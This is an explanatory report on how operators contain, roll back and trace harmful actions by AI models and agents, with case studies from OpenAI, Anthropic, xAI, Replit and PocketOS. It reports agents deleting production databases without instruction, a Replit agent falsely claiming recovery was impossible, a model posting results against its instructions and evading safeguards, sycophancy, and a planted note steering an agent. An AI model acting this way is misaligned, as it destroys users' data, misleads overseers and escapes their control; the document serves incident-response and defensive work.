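# Reversing, responding to and tracing the actions of AI models and agents

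## What has to be stopped, reversed and traced when an AI system misbehaves

Businesses and public bodies increasingly hand work to AI systems that can edit files, send messages, make payments and change database records. When such a system does something it should not have done, its operator has to stop it, reverse as much of the damage as possible, and find out where the action came from. Engineers and security teams worked out methods for all of this long before AI agents existed, and many still apply. Others assume either a person at a keyboard or a program that does the same thing every time, and an AI agent is neither. This is already a practical problem. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) notes that the attack traffic gave the victim no standard way to identify OpenAI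 as the source.

### The parts of a deployed system

A *model* is a trained network, defined by a very large set of numbers (its weights), that takes in text and produces text. That text can include requests for action, but the model cannot carry them out by itself. An *agent* is a model running in a loop with tools, which let its outputs change files, accounts or other systems. The *harness* is the software that runs this loop. It gives the model its instructions, runs the tool calls it requests, and returns the results so that the model can produce its next step. A *session* is one continuous run or conversation with its own history. A user, a schedule or another agent can start one.

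An AI system usually involves at least two organisations. The *provider* develops and serves the model, and the *deployer* uses it in a product or an organisation. Together they look after at least eight parts of the system, and a fault in any one can cause bad behaviour while the others work as designed.

| Part | What it does | How it can cause trouble on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the network learned in training | Training can leave a tendency that surfaces only in some situations |
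| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions ahead of any request | One badly chosen line can affect every answer |
| Safety filters | Block some inputs and outputs | Loose settings let harmful requests through; tight ones stop legitimate work |
| Serving software | Runs the weights on the provider's machines | A bug can corrupt the output of a sound model |
| Harness | Runs the loop and keeps the session's history | It can drop part of the history, so that the model continues without its earlier reasoning |
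| Tools | Let the agent query a database, send an e-mail and so on | A delete function may have no confirmation step and no undo |
| Memory | Carries notes and documents from one session to the next | A false entry misleads every later session that loads it |
| Credentials | Keys, passwords or tokens that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission | A token broader than the task lets a small mistake reach important data |

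Each part also has its own version history. A provider replaces weights in planned releases, a deployer may edit a system prompt at any time, and memory can change with every session. *Rollback* means returning a model, its configuration or an affected system to an earlier known state, so whoever orders one must first decide which part to return and to what date.

Deciding which part to reverse can be hard even for the company that built everything. In early March 2026 Anthropic began looking into complaints that Claude Code, its coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three unrelated changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, and it reversed this on April 7. On March 26 it shipped a harness change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than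 an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn as well until a fix on April 10. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies, and it removed the line on April 20 after one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) states that the problem did not affect the model weights, so restoring older weights would not have fixed any of the three faults.

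The parts also depend on one another. Engineers design a harness around assumptions about a particular model's weaknesses, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it neared the limit of how much text it could take in, so Anthropic's engineers added resets to the harness. An operator who restores old weights under a newer harness may therefore be running a combination that nobody has tested.

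### An invented example: the deleted customer records

In a hypothetical case, an employee asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records from the company's database. The agent starts a second agent to do the deleting. While comparing entries, the second agent reads a note in a customer file stating that accounts of this type are obsolete and can be deleted. It then deletes 400 live records, using a service account (a login for software rather than a person) that several of the company's agents share. The database log for that day lists several thousand deletions under the account's name, most of them genuine duplicates, but doesn't record the employee, either agent or the note. The company learns that something is wrong when a customer calls about a missing order.

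Something close to this has happened. PocketOS makes software for car rental firms, and its founder says that a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) wiped the firm's production database and its volume-level backups with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the agent found a token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account, and that Railway's system carried out the request as it would have for any script. The agent had been working on something unrelated and treated deleting the database as a reasonable step, though nobody had told it to. Tom's Hardware reported that PocketOS got its data back.

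### Three tasks that wait on each other

The invented company has to stop the deletions and reverse them. *Containment* means stopping an incident from spreading, by halting runs, cutting access or revoking credentials. The company may be able to reverse the deletions with a rollback, which here means restoring the records. A rollback cannot undo every effect. If the database had automatically e-mailed 400 customers to say that their accounts were closed, restoring a backup would not unsend the messages, and the company would have to send a correction. The correction would be a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets one that cannot be undone, as a refund offsets a payment.

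Someone also has to run the response, which means deciding how serious the event is and who is in charge, keeping the evidence, telling the people affected, and judging when the agents may work again. An event can require this response even without an intruder. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, treats any undesirable or unexpected behaviour of an AI system as an AI incident if it causes immediate or potential harm to people or property, whether or not anyone intended it.

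The remaining task is *attribution*, which means using records to link an action to the model, session, agent, account or person behind it. A *trace* is the linked records of every step in one task, joined by a common identifier. A *tamper-evident log* lets investigators detect whether any record was later altered or deleted. Some products are now designed to keep much of this information. For example, Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a session as an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, from which an engineer can reconstruct a whole run.

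In practice, the company cannot finish any of these jobs separately. It cannot restore the records until someone knows which 400 of the day's several thousand deletions were wrong. Restoring the whole database from last night's backup would recover those records, but it would also bring back all the duplicates and erase every order taken since. The company also cannot revoke the right credential until someone knows which one the agent used. That credential is a shared account, and revoking it halts every other agent that relies on it, including those doing useful work. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns more generally that an organisation that cannot tell how far an incident reaches may suspend far more of its systems than it needs to.

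Tracing also depends on how the system is stopped. A second agent left running goes on changing the database that investigators need to examine, while a hasty shutdown may destroy the session history that contains the note. Responders therefore tend to act on partial knowledge, restricting access broadly at first and narrowing the restrictions as they learn more. In October 2026 three US agencies, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published ten voluntary practices for such cases. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies ask operators to preserve weights, environments, logs and even rejected tool calls, to revoke the credentials that the agent accessed, and to rebuild from verified baselines of weights, harness code and tool configurations. Operators can rebuild this way only if they recorded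 those baselines before the incident.

### Four questions inside "who did it?"

People at the company could give several correct answers to the question "Who deleted the records?" because it combines four separate questions.

The second agent acted, in one particular session, running a particular version of the model and harness. The database log records only the shared account, so it can't be used to tell this agent from the others using that account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate identifier for each running instance, because identical copies can't be told apart by an identifier for the model or the type of agent. Tracing is harder across company boundaries. An outside victim sees the harmful action but not the session behind it, while the provider sees the model calls but not what they led to. Chocron and colleagues call this split the observability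 gap.

Tracing an action includes identifying the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acted. A *delegation chain* is the sequence of grants by which authority passes from a principal to an agent and on to further agents. Here the chain runs from the employee to the first agent and then to the second. The employee authorised the removal of duplicates, but nobody authorised the removal of live records, which the service account was technically able to perform. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends that companies record why a system allowed each action, separately from who the agent was, and notes that shared service accounts and borrowed user tokens make attribution difficult.

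The note is the most likely cause of the deletions, but an investigator who had only the employee's request and the final deletions would probably blame the wording of the request, or the model. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that responders may blame a user's instruction when the decisive input was untrusted data from a tool. It also cites a study in which people mistook poisoned shared memory for a misaligned model. If the company rewrites its instructions to staff but leaves the note in place, the next agent to open the file may do the same thing. There is also rarely a single cause. The records would probably have survived without the note, and they would certainly have survived if the service account had not had permission to delete them.

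The cause also determines what kind of event this was. *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST slides (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), proposes two categories: incidents in which an AI system is the object of an attack, and incidents in which it is the subject, because its use or failure does harm. The three agencies' October practices define a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator set. (They call it an "SI control incident", because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence".) National Law Review explains that an action does not count as uninstructed if an adversary directed it. Nobody can tell from the database log which kind of event the 400 deletions were. They were part of an attack on the company if an outsider planted the note for an agent to find, but they look like a control incident if a colleague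 wrote it two years ago as a reminder to himself.

The employee, the manager who let several agents share one account, the team that owns the database, or the provider might be answerable. Which of them is depends on roles, contracts and law, and even a perfect trace would not settle it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests assigning accountability in advance, to system owners or to those who approve an agent's permissions, so that it does not depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards. That seems right for the invented case, because the agent that acted cannot be answerable to anyone and the employee who gave the order asked for something harmless.

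### Why ordinary software practice transfers only in part

Backups, version control and narrow permissions all work for AI systems, but some of the assumptions behind them don't hold. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. Its report, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, concludes that response procedures built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI.

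Engineers normally confirm the cause of a fault by reproducing the fault. A language model usually picks each piece of text partly by chance, so the same request can lead to different actions on different runs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* lists this among the workshop's findings as an obstacle to forensic work. The invented company could run its second agent on the same file ten times and see no deletions, but that would not rule out the note as the cause. It would have to compare how often deletions occur with and without the note over many runs. Causes can be hard to confirm for other reasons too. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause of the Claude Code harness bug, partly because two unrelated experiments hid it from the company's own testers.

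An agent can delete 400 records before anyone reads the first alert, and workshop participants warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond. Disconnecting one machine is a standard response to an intruder, but it may not help when the agent reaches many tools and connected services from elsewhere. Copies of an agent share weights and instructions, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. The October practices therefore advise pausing similar agents along with the one that misbehaved.

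The hardest difference is that a permitted action can still be wrong. Much security monitoring looks for intruders, forged credentials or forbidden requests, but the database in the invented example received 400 valid requests from an account entitled to make them. Human employees use judgement to avoid some actions that they are allowed to take but shouldn't. As Abdelwahab puts it, a person running a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* summarises joint guidance from May 2026 in which the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand raised the same worry, that controls designed for people may not carry over to agents.

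Even so, Railway's fix after the PocketOS deletion was conventional. Its dashboard already delayed every deletion by 48 hours, which gave people time to change their minds. The programming interface that the agent used had no such delay, and Railway added one.

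## Returning a deployed model to an earlier version

When a new version of a model behaves badly, the obvious remedy is to restore the previous one. O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made an early case for preparing such withdrawals in advance in *Deployment corrections* (2023). They were concerned with catastrophic risks, and argued that tests before release will miss some dangers, partly because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release. They concluded that developers should decide beforehand what would trigger a withdrawal, who may order one, and what customers would use in the meantime. The best-documented withdrawals since then involved milder faults, such as flattery, garbled text and offensive posts, but needed much the same preparation.

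### The steps of a rollback

A provider can return to an earlier version of a model only if it kept a *snapshot*, which is a fixed, dated copy. The snapshot has to include the system prompt, filters and serving software as well as the weights, and the provider also needs a record of which combination was running when. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters recreated older behaviour of xAI's chatbot Grok just by running it with the system prompts that xAI had used at different times.

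The provider then releases the new version to a small share of traffic, often called a canary group, while everyone else stays on the old one. This limits how many people a fault can affect. It also makes the comparison fair, since both versions handle the same kinds of request in the same week. Engineers compare user ratings, error rates and complaints, and read samples of the conversations.

Someone should decide before release which results will lead to a reversal. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who designs a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Evidence of this would lead to an emergency meeting, after which only safety-critical customers would keep the model and everyone else would go back to an older one. Some triggers can work automatically, which suits faults that spread faster than people can meet. Others have to rely on judgement because nobody can list every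 fault in advance. An unnecessary withdrawal interrupts every customer, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses such as filtering outputs and a high one for shutting a model down.

Engineers return to the earlier version by redirecting requests to it from the new one. This is quick if the old version is still running on enough machines, and slower if they have to load it again. Conversations already under way are a problem because the restored version takes in their history as context, including text the faulty version wrote.

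Finally, the provider has to check that the behaviour has gone. Engineers repeatedly send the restored system the requests that exposed the fault, because a single good answer could be luck. They also monitor live traffic for a while.

How fast all this goes, and what it costs, depends on which part of the system the provider reverts.

| Part reverted | Speed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Fast, because it is only text | Affects every answer, and may not overcome a tendency that training left in the weights |
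| Safety filter | Fast if it means changing a setting, slower if it means replacing a trained filter | A looser old filter lets through requests that the new one caught; a stricter one blocks legitimate work again |
| Serving software | Depends on how many kinds of hardware and cloud service run the model | Brings back any bug that the update had fixed |
| Weights | About 24 hours for GPT-4o in 2025 | Removes every improvement in the release along with the fault, and may not suit a newer prompt or harness |

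### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known return to earlier weights involved GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI saw this as a safety concern because some people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

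The fault came from training. OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely if they score well on a set of reward signals. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but they had combined them all into a single model, so they could not remove one afterwards and had to withdraw the whole update.

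Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and had not explicitly asked the testers to look for it, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' concerns and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision.

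In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. That seems right, and the A/B test may have been misleading. It measured whether users liked the answers, and users tend to like sycophantic answers. Testing ten times as many people would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong result.

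The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on April 25. OpenAI watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Some users therefore had the faulty version for four or five days.

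OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and release some updates to volunteers first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected few people to notice. OpenAI published these commitments within a week of the reversal, so they show only what it intended to do.

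### Faults in serving software and prompts

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving systems, not in the model weights, made its Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports the share of requests affected for only one bug, a routing error that began on August 5 and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first the error affected about 0.8% of that model's requests. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers made it more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.

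An error that affects a small share of requests can still reach many users. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too. The share of requests sent to the wrong servers never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4, but it didn't reach every platform until September 18.

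The other two bugs came from changes in late August. A faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and engineers reversed it on September 2. A rewrite of the code that selects each next piece of text exposed a hidden compiler bug, which could drop the most likely choice. Engineers rolled back the rewrite for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Claude Opus 3 on September 12. They also rolled it back for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they could not reproduce the bug there.

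Anthropic took far longer to find out what to reverse than to reverse it. It already released changes to canary groups and ran benchmarks, but the benchmarks were noisy and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the scores did not show the problems users reported. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints looked random. Anthropic has since written more sensitive tests and said it would run quality checks continuously on live systems. According to the incident log in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company had fixes in place for all three causes by September 12 and monitored them for five more days before closing the incident.

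The text-selection bug also shows that an older version of a program can still contain a fault. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a related fault, which happened to hide the compiler bug. Engineers removed the workaround in the August rewrite because they thought they had solved the underlying problem. Rolling back restored the workaround but left the compiler bug in place, so Anthropic also switched to a slightly less efficient method that avoids the bug.

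xAI's faults in 2025 were mainly in Grok's instructions. On May 14 someone changed the system prompt without authorisation, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor Grok around the clock.

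Less than two months later, on July 7, an update to the code behind Grok brought back a set of old instructions, and the next day the chatbot was posting antisemitic and pro-Nazi replies on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation. The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. Engineers then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to see which ones caused the behaviour. They traced it to lines that told Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering. xAI removed the old code and reorganised the system.

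More corrections followed within days. Willison (2025) describes how Grok 4 searched the web when users asked for its surname, and found a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI added lines to the prompt to stop both behaviors, and later had to extend one of them. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes Musk as saying that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that the problem was in the underlying model. A correction may also fail to carry over to the next version. xAI removed the permission to make "politically incorrect" statements from Grok 3's prompt, but The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports a similar permission in Grok 4's.

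xAI's promise to publish its prompts gave outsiders less than it seemed to. In July Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that one of the lines xAI blamed did not appear anywhere in its published prompt history, and he urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically. Even a complete history would leave gaps. The Decoder noted that Grok's answers about Musk and Donald Trump had changed in April although, according to xAI, the prompt had not.

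### Why small trials miss rare harms

The GPT-4o trial measured the wrong thing, but even a trial that measures the right thing can be too small. Suppose, to use invented rates, that the old version gives a seriously bad response in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and the new version does so in 2. The new version would then cause about 100 extra bad responses in a service's million daily conversations.

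To detect the difference, the provider gives each version the same number of conversations, *n*, and compares the results. A common standard is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power. This means that if the versions are really the same, the test wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time, and if the rates differ as supposed, it detects this 80% of the time. The usual approximation, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, is:

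n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.0002, this comes to about 235,000 conversations per version. In that trial, the provider would expect around 24 bad responses from the old version and 47 from the new one. If the new version received 1% of the traffic, collecting enough conversations would take more than three weeks. Common faults are much easier to find. Distinguishing a rate of 2 in 100 from 1 in 100 takes only about 2,300 conversations per version, which the provider would collect in under six hours at the same traffic share.

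Now suppose the provider stops after 10,000 conversations per version. It would expect one bad response from the old version and two from the new one, but the new version would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of producing none. Seeing none would be compatible with a true rate as high as 3 in 10,000, so it would not rule out that the harm had become twice as common.

Real trials are harder than this calculation suggests, because it assumes that the provider classifies every response correctly. If an automatic checker caught every bad response but also wrongly flagged 1 good response in 1,000, the provider would have to distinguish about 12 flags per 10,000 responses from 11, which takes around 1.8 million conversations per version. Faults may also cluster among a few users, as Anthropic's routing error did, in which case 10,000 conversations provide less information than 10,000 independent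 ones would.

Watching ordinary traffic is a poor way to find rare harms before a full release. Engineers can instead write tests that create situations where a harm is much more likely than in normal use. This only works for harms that somebody has thought of. For the rest, the provider has to widen the release in stages and keep the old version ready long after the early trial ends.

### Restricting a model without replacing it

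A provider can sometimes restrict a model instead of withdrawing it. O'Brien and colleagues list options that include blocking particular users, limiting requests per hour, filtering outputs, forbidding high-stakes uses, and stopping the model from using tools. The provider can also keep a list of approved customers, such as emergency services, who retain access when others lose it. These measures make most sense when the harm depends on something specific, such as a tool, or when the previous version can't do the job.

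In 2026 OpenAI restricted an unreleased model built to work on hard problems for very long periods without supervision. A limited group of staff was using it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model sometimes acted outside its limits, which the company's existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models tended to stop at such limits, but going back to them would have meant losing the persistence that made this one useful.

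OpenAI paused access instead. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, whereas earlier controls had checked one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

Before restoring access, engineers recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. But the model does not necessarily do the same thing twice, and the recreated situations were imperfect copies, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the replay was useful evidence but not proof that the problem was gone. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and continued to monitor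 the model. On July 20, after several weeks, it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. Pausing the model could not undo everything it had done. It had posted a result publicly against its instructions, and other people had used the method before OpenAI withdrew the post.

A developer can also restore access piece by piece. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI later brought back a narrower way for its research systems to run code, and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume.

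### What a rollback cannot fix

All of this depends on the provider controlling the machines that run the model. Once a model's weights have been published or leaked, anyone with a copy can keep running it. A developer that published them can take down the download page and release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their framework because they consider the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for those models.

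Customers who use a hosted model have a different difficulty, because their own products may depend on a particular version. They can request a model by an *alias* such as "gpt-4o", which leads to whichever version the provider currently recommends, or by a dated name such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which leads to a fixed snapshot. Choosing the snapshot is called *pinning*. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) treats the failure to pin as a design flaw and recommends recording the exact version with every run. Pinning protects customers from a bad update, but a customer who has pinned the bad version will keep using it until they change the name or the provider withdraws it.

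Many customers can't easily tell which version of a model they are using. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine model providers in *Silent Updates*. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only five documented names that customers could pin, and only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias pointed to. None published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model in service was the one described in its safety tests. A customer might therefore notice that the answers had changed without knowing that the provider had released a faulty update or reversed it.

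Outsiders can detect some changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent hosted models the same short request every hour and checked for shifts in the probabilities of the returned text, for about 14 cents a year. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. All but three were in open-weight models, which customers might have expected to be the most stable.

Changing versions can break a product even when the newer model is better overall. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance got worse in 22.9% of cases. Sharp declines were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt left unstated, probably because the product had been relying on the old model's habits. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises customers to pin versions where they can and to rerun their tests after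 every update. Tests should also be rerun after a reversal, because a customer may have rewritten its prompts to suit the version being withdrawn. However, *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications that had to move off discontinued models, cites an argument that ordinary regression testing doesn't fit hosted models well, because vendors control the updates and the outputs vary.

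This dependence makes providers reluctant to act. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had built on either. They worried that companies would hesitate more once their models were part of other products. They recommend that providers write the right to withdraw a model into contracts, make exceptions to uptime guarantees, and agree on fallbacks with customers for whom an interruption would be dangerous. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update within days even though GPT-4o had far more users than Tay or Galactica, but it had a working earlier version to offer those users.

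Some users will also want the faulty version back. People in OpenAI's trial had liked the sycophantic GPT-4o, and Engadget reports that some users on X complained after xAI's July fix and called for the return of "MechaHitler". Popularity is a poor reason to keep a harmful version, but providers should expect complaints after a reversal and should not take them as proof that the restored version is worse.

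Sometimes, though, the earlier version is worse overall. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked successive versions of several models to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared the grades with those of human assessors. When they moved from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, they found a regression rate of 6.7%, the share of cases that the older version had graded correctly and the newer one had not. Going back would recover those cases but give up a gain of 13 to 17 percentage points in agreement with the human grades.

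An older version may also have the fault that led to the withdrawal. In a hypothetical case in *Deployment corrections*, a company shuts down a model that has been secretly acquiring computing power. The company tests whether earlier models would do the same before using any of them as a replacement.

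## Undoing what an agent has done

Restoring an agent's older weights changes what it does next, but doesn't reverse what it has already done, such as deleting files or paying invoices. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its context, which is the text the model works from, and everything the agent has changed in the outside world. An operator can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse the outside changes.

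An agent's actions are hard to undo partly because other people own many of the systems it touches. A company can restore its own disk, but it can't take a message out of a customer's inbox or a payment out of a supplier's bank account. Researchers have paid little attention to how to undo agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism.

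### Reversible, compensable and final actions

Operators can plan for recovery only if they know beforehand which actions they can undo. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each.

| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a file | The agent may act alone |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | The agent may act, then notify someone |
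| Compensable | Buying a refundable ticket | Ask first, or set a budget in advance |
| Hard to recover | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | E-mailing a customer list to an outsider | Never without a person's authorisation |

An action is exactly reversible only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the agent's principal can restore that state without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. For example, a company that publishes confidential prices by mistake can restore the old web page in seconds, but it can't exactly reverse the mistake if competitors have already copied the prices.

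Compensating for an action leaves some of its effects in place. A refund returns a customer's money, but the customer may have gone without it for a week and paid a bank charge in the meantime. *POLAR* (2026) accounts for this when it scores each proposed action. An action with a true inverse gets the highest score, one that can only be compensated for loses points according to what the compensation fails to recover, and one that can be neither reversed nor compensated for gets zero.

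A tool's name often isn't enough to tell which class an action belongs to. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether unsaved text survives when a browser tab is closed and reopened. Text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. People also disagree about the labels. Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's draft ratings, mostly by approving an AI assistant's suggestions, and only 75 stayed the same. Another 67 became more severe, partly because of different assumptions about who might have seen a change.

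### Snapshots and later changes

The most familiar way to undo something is to restore a saved copy, which developers of agents usually call a *checkpoint*. The harness saves the state before the agent acts and records which step the copy belongs to. To roll back, it replaces the current state with the copy. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves and restores an agent's whole sandbox (an isolated computing environment), including its files and running programs. It makes the copy while the agent waits for the model's next response, so most of the copying time adds no delay, and it can restore a recent copy within milliseconds.

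A checkpoint covers only what the harness can copy. *Planarian* (2026) notes that earlier sandbox systems leave out remote data, and proposes linking the sandbox to databases that support branches, so that both can return to the same moment. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a consistent snapshot can contain a document that failed validation or a plan based on outdated assumptions. Somebody therefore has to choose a checkpoint from before the fault, which may not be the latest one.

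Restoring an earlier copy is most dangerous when other people have kept working. Waghmare and Sufi simulated an agent's edit to a text file, followed by a second writer's edit, and compared three ways of undoing the first. Restoring the whole file erased the second writer's work every time. Restoring it only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit protected that work but left the agent's edit in place. The third method, a *three-way merge*, compares the original file, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both edits changed the same line, it stopped and left the decision to a person.

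Undo commands can also act on the wrong change. In another test, an agent saved a change in Git, the standard version-control program, and a colleague then saved another. The documented command for undoing the latest change removed the colleague's entry from the project's history and left the agent's.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application on Replit, a service where users describe software and an agent writes it. SaaStr reports that after nine days the agent deleted a live production database containing 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had told it not to change anything without permission.

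The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but the engineer Vanlightly also writes that the rollback restored the data.

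Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. Either is plausible, since a model can give a confident answer about backups without checking them. Anyone in his position should check the backup system directly and soon, because services delete old backups, and recoverable data may be lost if people believe a false claim that recovery is impossible.

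The Stack quotes Replit's warning that a rollback also removes later edits, including the user's own, along with database changes and the agent's conversation context.

SaaStr thought the biggest problem was that the agent had direct access to live data during development. Fortune reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now says in its documentation that the agent can read a copy of the production database but can't change the database itself.

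### What coding agents' checkpoints cover

Several coding agents offer a rewind or rollback command, but none of the three below covers everything that its agent can change.

| Product | What a checkpoint restores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files that Claude changed with its editing tools, the conversation, or both | Changes made by shell commands, most edits by subagents, most edits made outside the session, and linked files |
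| CodeBuddy Code | Files, the conversation, or both | Changes made by shell commands |
| Replit | Files, the development database and the agent's memory | The production database |

The gap for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) matters most because agents often use them to delete and move files. Anthropic warns that rewinding Claude Code can't undo these changes, and CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* describes the same limit. A user could rewind a session, see the edited files restored, and not notice that a deleted folder is still missing. Anthropic advises people to also keep using version control such as Git.

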